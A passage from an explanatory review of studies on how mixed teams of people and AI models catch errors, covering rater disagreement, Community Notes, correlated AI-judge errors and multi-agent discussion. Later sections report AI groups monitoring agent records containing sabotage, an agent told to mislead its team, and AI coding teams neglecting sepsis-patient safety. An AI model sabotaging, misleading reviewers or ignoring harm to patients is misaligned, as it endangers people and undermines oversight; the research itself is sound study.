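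The last column shows the joint sensitivity a pair would have if they knew how reliable each member was and weighted their impressions accordingly. This is √(s₁² + s₂²), which is never lower than the expert's sensitivity. Even a weak novice adds some information, so a pair that does worse than its expert has given the novice too much weight.

People seem to find it difficult to weight a partner's opinion by the partner's ability. In *Equality Bias Impairs Collective Decision-Making Across Cultures*, Mahmoodi, Bang and colleagues (2015) studied how pairs in Denmark, Iran and China made joint decisions. The better member of a pair tended to give the partner's opinion too much weight and the weaker member too little, as if their abilities were more equal than they were. This continued even when the researchers showed them how well each was doing or paid them for correct answers.

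This bias towards equality is compatible with the evidence that juniors stay silent, because the pairs in these experiments had no difference in rank and both members had to state an opinion. At work, an expert may never hear a junior's doubt, or may give it too little weight because of the junior's position. An organisation that encourages juniors to speak could then have the opposite problem if its experts start deferring out of politeness. Neither experiment shows which mistake is more common among people who review AI outputs.

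The 41% threshold is also specific to tasks in which people can share only an impression and how sure they are of it. Once the accounting trainee has pointed to the mismatch, either she or the partner can check it by adding up the figures, so the trainee's overall skill no longer matters. The threshold is more relevant to questions such as whether a faint shadow on a scan is a tumour.

### Conditions for a useful challenge

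No study in this area has tested a full set of rules for novices who challenge experts about an AI's output. Some of the conditions below have stronger support than others.

| Condition | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|
| The novice has enough skill at the particular question | Tested in pairs doing a visual task; inferred for AI outputs |
| The team can check the error once someone points it out | Inferred |
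| The novice records a judgment before hearing the expert's view or seeing the AI's answer | Tested separately for colleagues' views and AI answers, with mixed results |
| Juniors learn a specific way to raise a concern | Tested in medical simulations, with mixed results |
| The novice looks for something different from what the expert is looking for | Partly tested in medical imaging, but not by comparing novices with experts |
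| The expert has to answer the challenge with evidence | Inferred |

A private first judgment does not protect people who have little knowledge to base it on. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, participants made an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, but on average they rated the correct answer only slightly more likely than not, so they had no firm view to defend. The five junior specialists in the diagnosis study also answered first, and each still ended up with a wrong diagnosis in at least 32 of the 35 cases that the AI got wrong. Recording a first judgment is still useful because, if a novice wrote down an answer that differed from the AI's and then dropped it, the expert can see that she had a doubt and ask about it.

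An expert's duty to answer a novice's challenge would work best if it required the expert to check the disputed point. If a trainee says a total is wrong, the partner would have to redo the sum or show why the two figures should differ, rather than reply that the report looks fine. This would make the outcome depend less on rank and confidence. But every false alarm would take up the expert's time, so an organisation might limit the duty to errors that could do serious harm or that take only a few minutes to check. If neither person can settle a question, such as a doubtful shadow on a scan, the expert could pass the case to another specialist who has not heard either opinion.

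## Errors that depend on the reviewer's background or opinions

A second specialist can often settle a doubt about a shadow on a scan, because the patient either has a tumour or does not. Other faults cannot be checked against a fact in this way, so reviewers may agree on exactly what a model produced and still disagree about whether an image is biased or a reply is insulting.

*SimBench* (2025) describes an example from a collection of 990 chatbot conversations that 173 people in the United States and India rated for safety. A user said that everything was fine, and the chatbot replied that the user didn't have to talk to it. One reader could take this reply as considerate and another as a rebuke.

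Sometimes a reviewer's background gives her knowledge, such as what a dialect word means, and colleagues can look it up once she has explained it. At other times, background or politics shapes what the reviewer objects to. Two people may both see that a summary gives one party's case more space, but perhaps only a supporter of the other party calls that an error, and explaining the objection won't necessarily persuade anyone.

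### Counting errors without an agreed answer

To calculate a detection rate, a researcher needs a list of the real errors. When people disagree about what belongs on it, the rate depends on whose list the researcher uses. Suppose two panels review 100 AI-generated images. Panel A marks 20 as offensive and panel B marks 12, with 8 images on both lists.

| What counts as a fault | Faults in total | Panel A finds | Panel B finds |
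|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever A marked | 20 | 100% | 40%, with 4 false alarms |
| Whatever B marked | 12 | 67%, with 12 false alarms | 100% |
| Anything either marked | 24 | 83% | 50% |
| Only what both marked | 8 | 100%, with 12 false alarms | 100%, with 4 false alarms |

Panel B's detection rate ranges from 40% to 100% depending on what counts as an error, although its verdicts never change. If anything that either panel marked counts as an error, a team that pools both lists always gets a perfect score, so the test can't show that mixing the panels helped. Researchers can instead have a third group decide what counts as an error, such as the people the images depict, but they then have to justify choosing that group.

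### How ratings of AI images vary with the rater

The most detailed evidence on real AI outputs comes from Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?* They recruited 637 people, spread roughly equally across 30 groups defined by gender, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 AI-generated images with their prompts, and rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it.

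The table gives the chance that a rater from one group scored an image as more harmful than a rater from another group did. A figure of 50% would mean no difference.

| Comparison | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 55% | 52% |
| Black raters higher than White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Ages 18–27 higher than ages 44 and over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

These average differences are small, and they shrink when people estimate how others would react, but they can still change the verdict on particular images. Rastogi and colleagues simulated ordinary safety reviews by repeatedly drawing five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and comparing the averages. Of the 450 images in the "bias" category, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters would each, as a group, probably have flagged 24 to 28 (5% to 6%) that the remaining raters passed. Age made no large difference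 for violent or sexually explicit images.

Before this study, five reviewers trained in a safety policy had judged every image. They missed many of the biased images that the mixed panel caught, but fewer of the violent and explicit ones. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that judging bias takes more knowledge of context and culture.

The comparison has the same weakness as the invented panels, because "missed" means only that the trained reviewers disagreed with the mixed panel. The researchers also took the higher of each rater's two scores, which makes the panel look stricter. They did not know the trained reviewers' backgrounds, so they could not separate the effect of policy training from that of life experience. They had also deliberately chosen images on which opinion was already split, so background would probably change fewer verdicts in an ordinary stream of outputs.

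### Lay people looking for harm

Raters in that study judged images that somebody else had picked. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked people to find harmful outputs themselves. They built a website for testing the image generator Stable Diffusion, and 45 students at a US university used it alone for 40 minutes. The students filed 164 reports, and in each they described what they had seen, why it could be harmful and to whom.

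Personal experience gave one student, who came from Pakistan, a reason to try the prompt "Pakistani people", but the student saw nothing wrong with the images until the site displayed them beside those for "Indian people". The Pakistani images were of noticeably lower quality, which the student reported as unfair. Of all the reports, 74% compared the outputs of different prompts. The site encouraged this by offering a side-by-side view. No group worked without that view, so the study can't show how many faults the students would have missed without it.

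The students could also see which topics other people's reports had covered. Twelve of the 45 said that this encouraged them to look at neglected topics, and the student from Pakistan then looked for harm to disabled people because few others had. The students came from varied academic fields, but race and gender still made up 69% of the labels they used for the groups affected, and nobody filed a report labelled with both disability and education.

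Deng and colleagues then asked 84 other people, recruited online, whether they could understand why each reporter had found the output harmful. On average, 80% could. For a few reports, most of these checkers did not understand the complaint but every member of the research team did. The researchers suspect that these reporters belonged to groups with few members among the checkers. If so, a majority vote would discard the findings that an organisation had recruited those reporters to provide. Review meetings similarly tend to drop defects that only one inspector noticed.

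Written discussion was more informative than a vote in such cases. Over three weeks, 17 of the students posted 62 comments on one another's reports. Some comments added evidence, and others disagreed. For example, one student argued that the generator had given angry men and angry women very similar faces. Industry practitioners who read the comments said they showed why students disagreed, while a vote would have shown only how many did.

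A larger study found less evidence that background matters. Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Detection*, recruited 110 lay people online to assess 13 AI systems of the kind governments use, such as one that ranks applicants for public housing. Working alone, each participant read descriptions of up to three systems, rated how risky a mistake by each would be, and named the groups it might harm.

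Gender, age, income, education and minority status did not predict the risk ratings, and neither did answers to a questionnaire about personal values. But some people were consistently more worried than others, and these differences accounted for about 37% of the variation in ratings.

In 81.5% of responses, participants named at least one group that the researchers considered at risk, but on average they named only about half of those groups. If two people's omissions were independent, together they would name about 77% of the groups. The real figure is probably lower, because participants tended to overlook the same groups. They usually mentioned race and national origin where relevant, but named parents in only 29% of the cases where the researchers expected it. As in Salgado's usability study, the researchers wrote the answer key, so any group they had not listed counted as a false alarm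 when a participant named it.

The two studies of background conflict less than they appear to. Jackson and colleagues had at most 330 risk ratings, compared with nearly 32,000 responses in the image study, and could easily have missed differences as small as those between 50% and 57%. Their participants also judged descriptions of systems, which state what the system does and to whom, whereas people looking at an image have to notice the stereotype themselves.

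### Diversity among the people who build AI systems

A team can also introduce bias before there is any output to review. Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, gave 27 pairs of software engineering students a list of 24 possible features for an AI system that assesses loan applications. Eight features promoted fair treatment, eight risked unfair treatment (one would single out applicants from low-income neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny) and eight were neutral. Each pair spent about an hour giving every feature a priority from 1 (do not build) to 4 (build now).

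The researchers paired the students at random and asked about their sexual orientation afterwards. In 13 pairs at least one member identified as LGBTQIA+, and in 14 both identified as heterosexual.

| Average per pair | At least one LGBTQIA+ member | Both heterosexual |
|---|---|---|
| Fair features given top priority (of 8) | 1.69 | 2.21 |
| Risky features rejected (of 8) | 5.23 | 4.29 |
| Both of these together (of 16) | 6.92 | 6.50 |
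| Clear mistakes: fair features rejected or risky ones given top priority (of 16) | 2.15 | 2.29 |

Magalhães and colleagues conclude that diversity in sexual orientation strengthens awareness of fairness, but their figures only weakly support this. The overall lead is less than half a decision out of 16, and they ran no significance tests because the sample was too small. The heterosexual pairs, however, gave top priority to more of the fair features.

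The mixed pairs rejected more risky features than the heterosexual pairs did, mainly because the heterosexual pairs gave more of them a middling score. The published averages imply that both kinds of pair gave top priority to between 1.4 and 1.5 risky features.

The task also differs from reviewing outputs, because each feature came with a sentence saying what it would do. Students had to weigh a risk they had already been shown, whereas someone checking loan decisions would have to discover from the decisions themselves that applicants from certain neighbourhoods were faring worse.

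Professional developers tend to believe that diversity helps. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, conducted 25 interviews with members of four AI teams at one software company in Brazil and Portugal. They grouped the answers into six roles for diversity, including bringing in perspectives that help identify bias, adding empathy and acting as a safeguard. Because the interviews record beliefs, we can't tell from them whether these teams caught more bias than less diverse teams would have. People who value diversity may also remember the occasions when it helped better than those when it made no difference.

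In an earlier experiment, *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured errors directly. They had about 400 machine-learning engineers each write a program to predict people's mathematics test scores from biographical details, then ran the programs on 20,000 people whose real scores they knew. They found no evidence that women, engineers from minorities, or engineers who showed less implicit bias on a psychological test wrote less biased programs. Most of the bias came from the data the researchers supplied.

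But the engineers' errors were correlated within demographic groups, particularly by gender. Two men's programs were more likely to be wrong about the same people in the same direction, so averaging a man's predictions with a woman's improved accuracy. A short formula shows why. If two programs have equally large errors that average zero, and the correlation between those errors is r, then:

Squared error of the average = squared error of one program × (1 + r) ÷ 2

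Averaging two programs leaves 75% of one program's squared error if their errors have a correlation of, for example, 0.5, and 50% if their errors are uncorrelated. Neither program has to be better than the other, so mixed pairs could gain even though no group of engineers was less biased.

This is rare evidence that demographic diversity can reduce correlated errors on a question with a right answer. But it concerns programs that people wrote, and the researchers created the "teams" by averaging the work of engineers who had worked separately. A review team can average scores in the same way, but not opinions about whether a sentence is an insult.

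### Notes that need approval from people who usually disagree

Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, is the largest working example of politically mixed review. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Since September 2025, outside developers and X itself have also been able to run AI systems that write notes, so politically mixed raters now review AI outputs on a large scale.

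Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, who work on the programme, report that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes that X showed to the public in June 2026. X labels notes from AI writers as AI-generated when it shows them to raters, and human raters still decide which ones appear. The rule works as follows:

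1. Each rater marks a note helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0).
2. An algorithm uses everyone's past ratings to place each rater on a scale. Nobody tells it about politics, but the scale closely matches the divide between left and right.
3. It estimates two numbers for each note. One is a slant, which captures how far approval depends on the rater's position. The other is a helpfulness score, which captures the approval left over once slant has explained what it can.
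4. If the helpfulness score passes a threshold, X shows the note under the post.

The model behind steps 2 and 3 predicts each rating from a simple sum:

Rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's slant)

For example, suppose that 90 of 100 raters lean left (position −1) and 10 lean right (position +1), and ignore the first two terms.

| Note | Left-leaning raters who approve | Right-leaning raters who approve | All raters who approve | Helpfulness | Slant |
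|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 100% | 0% | 90% | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Note B would win a popular vote, but note A has the higher helpfulness score because its approval does not depend on politics. The rule therefore stops the larger side from outvoting the smaller one. *Request a Note* (2025) treats the slant as a measure of polarisation, with values further from zero indicating more disagreement among raters.

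The algorithm also pulls every score towards zero, so a note needs enough ratings to overcome the pull. Miller and colleagues put the effective minimum at ten. More than half of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, which means that many notes stay hidden because few people rated them.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) compared 1,614 notes that their own AI writer posted between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 notes that people had written on the same posts. The AI notes typically appeared later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human notes. But when Li and Bakker kept only the ratings of people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all marked a larger share of the AI notes as helpful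 than of the human notes.

The raters also noticed unnecessary notes, a fault that an automatic fact check might miss. Among raters with reservations about a note, 37% said that an AI note was not needed, compared with 26% for human notes. Often the AI had taken a joke, satire or an opinion literally and corrected it. Whether a joke needs correcting is a matter of judgment, and the raters who made that judgment had different political views.

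The rule measures agreement across a political divide rather than truth, so a false note can pass if both sides share the mistake, and an accurate one can fail if one side dislikes it. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. That is reassuring about the notes X shows, but it doesn't measure how many accurate notes never appear. Because the scale mostly follows politics, approval from both sides also doesn't mean that anyone with medical knowledge or experience of the group concerned has reviewed the note.

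AI writers could make the loss of accurate but divisive notes harder to see. The developers trained the dominant writer on past ratings to write notes that raters would find helpful. Other models then screen out drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, and can delete a posted note after as few as three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, and the writer used only 22% of all ratings, but a correct note that one side would resent may never reach the raters.

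A small review team won't have thousands of past ratings from which to estimate members' positions, but it can set quotas for each side. In the experiment in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025), at least three Democrats and three Republicans evaluated each note. The team could then require some approval from each side before it clears an output. It may be wise to keep members' allegiances out of the discussion, since *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) concludes that overt political signalling limits what people gain from working on notes together.

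### Whether this diversity adds accuracy or only disagreement

Even if people with different backgrounds reach different verdicts, a mixed team may not catch more errors. If there is no right answer, extra objections may only slow the review. Some of the disagreement is also unrelated to background. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points to changes in a rater's state during the work, so the same person might pass an image in the morning and reject it that evening.

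Demographic details are often poor predictors as well. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) had people label social media posts about US elections and found generally small links between labels and demographics. The strongest link, between political ideology and calling a post speculation, was 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One reply is that the disagreement has a pattern, which random carelessness would not produce. *PluriHarms* (2026) reports that raters' ethnicity, sexual orientation and political affiliation each affected how much weight they gave to harm to children when judging prompts. This answers the charge that the disagreement is noise, but it doesn't show that a mixed team is more accurate, because people's errors can follow a pattern too. Cowgill and colleagues' result is better evidence of accuracy because their engineers' predictions had a known right answer.

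Accuracy may be the wrong standard for outputs with no right answer. A company about to publish an image usually wants to know who will object and why. A single verdict of "acceptable" hides that. If the company instead learns that most reviewers accept the image but four of the five South Asian reviewers object, someone with authority can decide whether the objection should count. The company can count these objections separately from factual errors, so that neither distorts the count of the other.

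Such a report needs several people from each group. In the image study, agreement among all raters was only 0.24, where 1 is perfect. Young Black raters were the most cohesive group, agreeing with one another about 39% more than with outsiders, but they still disagreed a lot among themselves, so one young Black reviewer can't speak for the others. An organisation that can afford only a few reviewers could have candidates review a sample of past outputs and choose people who raise different objections and can explain them.

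## What AI reviewers add to a human team

An AI reviewer usually costs much less than another professional, so a team that can afford only a few people may be able to add several AI models. A model adds most if it tends to catch the errors that the people miss, and there is reason to expect this because people and AI models learn in very different ways. But the models learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes as one another.

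### How many opinions a panel of AI reviewers is worth

Researchers describe shared mistakes with an "effective number" of reviewers, meaning how many fully independent reviewers would provide as much evidence. If the errors of n reviewers have an average correlation of r, then:

Effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*SynthAVE* (2026) applied this to 21 AI judges that checked labels for e-commerce products. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so the panel was equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that above 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Adding a second judge from the same family therefore raises the equivalent number of independent judges from 1 to 1.31, while adding one from another family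 raises it to 1.49.

Other panels give similar results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine AI judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

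The panel in *SynthAVE* still outperformed each of its members. These figures don't show that AI models share more errors than people do, since the medical trainees who read cancer scans also shared many mistakes. To compare them, people and models would have to work on the same material.

### Doctors and AI models diagnosing the same cases

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, with 2,133 written medical cases. They used 40,762 diagnoses from doctors, more than half of whom were still in training, and had five AI models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnose the same cases. The task was to diagnose patients, not to review AI outputs.

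The groups were simulated, so no member saw another's answer:

1. Each doctor or model gave a diagnosis, usually as a ranked list of possible diseases.
2. Software matched and scored the diseases by the pooling method described earlier, with 1 point for a first place, half a point for a second and so on.
3. The researchers multiplied these points by a weight based on accuracy in a separate fifth of the cases. Each model had its own weight, while all doctors shared one.
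4. The disease with the most points became the group's first choice.

Suppose three members with equal weights each rank a different wrong disease first and the right one second. Each wrong disease gets 1 point and the right one gets 1.5, so the group chooses the right disease even though no member ranked it first. If two members had ranked the same wrong disease first, it would have scored 2 points and won.

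Four of the five models beat the average doctor, and all five combined beat 85% of the doctors. Mixed groups did better still. Adding one model to a group of doctors made the group more accurate, and adding either of the two best models helped more than adding another doctor. Adding a doctor to any single model, or to all five combined, also raised accuracy.

The table shows how often one side listed the correct disease when the other had left it out. The ranges cover the five models.

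| Who left out the correct disease | How often this happened | Who might have listed it | How often they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 34–54% of cases | One doctor | 30–38% of those cases |
| One model | 34–54% | Five doctors combined | 55–65% |
| One doctor | 49% | One model | 31–51% |
| Five doctors combined | 22% | One model | 17–32% |

Two models agreed on their first choice more often than a model and a doctor did, and the difference was especially large when both members of the pair were wrong. Members of a mixed group therefore tended to agree more on right answers than on wrong ones.

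The gain may be smaller in practice. The cases came from a teaching platform that may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones, and Zöller and colleagues regard the improvements they measured as an upper limit. Doctors helped the best model least, so they may add less to current models, which are much stronger than those in the study. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* points out that the study covered only diagnosis and that a correct diagnosis does not guarantee the best treatment.

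### AI and human reviewers of the same scientific papers

Peer review is closer to checking an output, although the papers in the largest comparison were written by people. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, collected the published reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same manuscripts, with access to any supplementary files and code. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms from the human and AI reviews.

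To measure overlap, the researchers compared criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper. Two criticisms matched if they made the same complaint about the same part of the paper. An AI judge did the matching, and the researchers corrected for its error rate.

| Reviewers | Pairs of criticisms that matched |
|---|---|
| Two humans | 3.4% |
| A human and an AI | 5.1% |
| Two AIs | 20.9% |

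The sixfold gap between the first and last rows exaggerates the difference, because the AI reviews were shorter. Each AI could make at most five criticisms and made 4.2 on average, compared with 8.8 for a human. The match rate falls as lists get longer, even when the lists are identical, from 25% for two lists of four items (four of 16 pairs) to 11% for two lists of nine (nine of 81). Multiplying the match rates in those two rows by the average length of a review gives roughly 0.9 matches per criticism between two AIs and 0.3 between two humans, so by this estimate AI reviewers repeated each other about three times as much as humans did.

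Replacing one human with one AI barely changed the panel's diversity. A second human raised 25.8% of the first human's criticisms, and an AI raised 27.1%, even though its list was shorter. Three AIs together raised 46.3%, less than the 61% or so they would have reached if each had independently raised 27%.

The AIs also made criticisms that no human had made. These accounted for 26% of the AIs' criticisms, and the scientists judged 82% of them correct, though they rated them highly significant less often than the criticisms that humans had also made. Some came from work that people tend to skip. For example, GPT-5.2 compared one paper's equations with its code and found that readers could not tell which version of a formula the researchers had used. The scientist who assessed that review admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

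AI reviewers raise more false alarms than the best human reviewers do. The AIs' criticisms were correct 82% to 86% of the time, compared with 92% for each paper's top-rated human and 79% for the lowest-rated. The scientists' most common complaint was that the AIs lacked knowledge of a field's norms. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out technical details that the laboratory CERN normally keeps internal. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5 reported that a paper had not corrected a known bias, although the paper described the correction. A specialist can dismiss such criticisms quickly, so a human and an AI may work better together than either does alone.

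### Combining people and AI to check code and AI outputs

Software studies also suggest that AI reviewers resemble one another more than they resemble people. In *PROBE* (2026), separate runs of GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other more than with the bugs that human maintainers had fixed, by a median ratio of 6.3 across 28 types of bug. When all nine runs found a bug, another model had an 87% chance of finding it too. However, maintainers don't fix every bug they know about, so part of the gap may reflect their priorities rather than which bugs they can find.

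*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) compared AI findings with bugs found before or after developers merged a change into the main code. Claude Opus 5's top five findings covered 79.6% of the bugs that people found before the merge and 64.2% of those found afterwards. Human reviewers had presumably missed the later bugs, so the model could have caught many that they didn't. These percentages don't count false alarms. Bugs in the company's internal code more often required knowledge of the field or evidence from running the program.

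In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested ways of checking facts in AI outputs. Using the AI rater's confidence to combine its ratings with people's gave better results than either alone. When people instead worked with an AI assistant, seeing its labels, explanations and confidence scores led them to over-rely on it. Showing them only search results and evidence led to more appropriate trust, which fits the earlier findings on groups that followed an AI's wrong answer.

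*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2024 study by McAleese and colleagues in which models trained to criticise code reviewed AI-written code. The models caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented some. People working with a model reported fewer invented bugs than the model alone.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) notes that a team still needs a way to use the difference between human and AI errors. One way is to merge the human and AI reviewers' separate lists of suspected errors, provided that someone then checks the merged list for false alarms.

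### Whether AI reviewers gain from discussion

Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, argue that diverse teams of AI models would search more widely and settle less quickly on a wrong answer. Their argument relies partly on Hong and Page's theorem, whose assumptions are disputed, and mainly concerns scientific discovery. Experiments give their view some support.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, formed groups of three small models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each model answered alone, then the group exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds to reach a consensus. In two review tasks, the models rated 100 machine-learning papers and judged how suspicious an AI agent's recorded actions were. In the other two tasks, they estimated the number of disks in a jar and forecast football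 results.

In all four tasks, the group's consensus was more accurate on average than the mean of its members' first answers. In the review of AI agents, discussion improved the ratings for 19 of the 25 records that contained sabotage. Ratings for the 25 harmless records stayed low, which suggests that the group had not simply become more suspicious of everything.

The researchers also formed groups from three copies of one model for the jar and paper tasks. Discussion did not significantly improve these groups' answers. This is consistent with earlier research. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) summarises studies in which debate between copies of one model often failed to beat majority voting on the same computing budget. The researchers did not run groups of copies on the sabotage records, so whether variety improves review of AI behaviour is untested.

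Mixed groups did not always beat the best single model, either. Google's model alone was more accurate than the mixed groups on the jar and the football, and Anthropic's was more accurate on the papers. Google's was the least accurate of the three at spotting sabotage, so an organisation could not have used results on other tasks to pick the best reviewer. In *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), which tested problem-solving, most mixed groups of small models scored between the best and worst single-model groups.

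### Whether AI teams defer to their best member

One possible reason is that the models compromise when they should defer to an expert. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had teams of four models solve problems together, rather than review work, by discussing each problem for four rounds and then voting. In one task, the team ranked 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash on the Moon, and only one member, the expert, had NASA's reasoning. The teams' errors were about 80% larger than the expert's when it worked alone, even when the other members knew who the expert was.

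In one transcript, the expert refused to rank a heating unit higher because spacesuits already control temperature, and another member proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse on two of the three tasks of this kind, and larger teams did worse than smaller ones. But compromising also protected teams from sabotage, so a member instructed to mislead the others had little effect.

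Pappu and colleagues also tested teams on five sets of 100 questions with known answers. The last column below shows what a team would score if it adopted a correct answer whenever any member had one.

| Questions | Team | Team told who was most expert | Best single member | Ideal team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (many subjects) | 86% | 86% | 86.5% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 76% | 83% | 78% | 88.8% |
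| SimpleQA (short facts) | 51% | 60% | 52% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28% | 36% | 29% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 63% | 75% | 73.5% | 79% |

The paper's headline losses of 6.3% to 41.1% compare the first column with the last. Teams did only slightly worse than their best single member, except in mathematics. When teams knew which member was most expert on each question, they beat their best single member on four of the five sets. The models were therefore worse at deferring to the expert in ranking tasks, which invite compromise, than on questions with one right answer. Checking whether a cited case exists is more like answering those questions, while rating how serious an error is may be more like ranking.

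Pappu and colleagues contrast their AI teams with human teams, which earlier studies found can match their expert once they know who it is. But people also have trouble weighting opinions by expertise. In the contrast experiments, pairs treated unequal partners as nearly equal. No study here put people and models through the same discussion, so the AI results are not evidence of how human reviewers would behave.

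### Assigned personas and prompted dissent

Organisations that use only one model can still give its copies different roles. Arman (2026), in *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?*, tested this with groups of five copies. Each group discussed a false claim, such as that eating lemons cures cancer, and then received a correction. Arman measured how often the groups accepted the correction.

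Some groups had fixed personas, including a sceptic and a defender of the conventional view. In others, every member was occasionally told to find a flaw in the consensus, either at random or when the members' answers became too similar.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini accepted the correction | Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 43.9% | 27.1% |
| Fixed personas | 35.8% | Not tested |
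| Dissent at random moments | 57.4% | 27.1% |
| Dissent when answers became too similar | 61.6% | 26.1% |

With GPT-4o-mini, personas made groups worse at accepting the correction and temporary dissent made them better. The difference between the two ways of timing the dissent was not statistically significant, so careful timing may be unnecessary.

Instructing Gemini 2.5 Flash to dissent made its answers more varied but did not help. In a sample of answers given under this instruction, 94% of Gemini's kept the false claim and gave a new reason for it. One group offered several biological explanations of how lemons cure cancer. For GPT-4o-mini, 24% of answers kept the claim with a new reason, and 49% gave it up. A manager who saw five different arguments for the same false claim could easily mistake them for five independent checks.

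The experiment measured whether groups accept a correction, but reviewers have to find the error first. The personas also differed from the reading roles used in software inspection, which give each person something specific to look for. The result is therefore weak evidence against assigning AI reviewers separate checks, and no evidence about assigning roles to people.

### Who checks the whole output

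Dividing work among AI agents can leave nobody checking the whole result. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied this in teams that built software and wrote consulting proposals, so their results also come from joint production rather than review. In one task, a manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because reaching 95% meant catching at least 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient.

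A single agent usually gave more weight to safety than a team did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower when a team built the program than when one agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

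Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams kept to their own part of the program and less often tested the complete system, noticed harm or tried to fix it. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only 4 points higher once the analysis accounted for these three behaviours. The AI that labelled the behaviours had access to each program's score, which could have biased its labels. The same explanation fitted the news task less well.

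Neither group chat nor having agents review each other's work reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewing agents were instructed to consider the safety of the whole system. The best results came from naming one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and having the manager write a safety document for everyone. In the sepsis task, the lead alone raised the share of cases caught by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team, the document alone by 15, and the two together by 32.

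This resembles the loafing that psychologists have observed in people who share a checking task, but the causes may differ, since an agent that stays within its assigned part may be following its instructions closely. A review team could use the same remedy by making one member responsible for the complete output, with the power to block it. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only teams of Anthropic's models, so it is still unknown whether this works when people and AI reviewers share the job.
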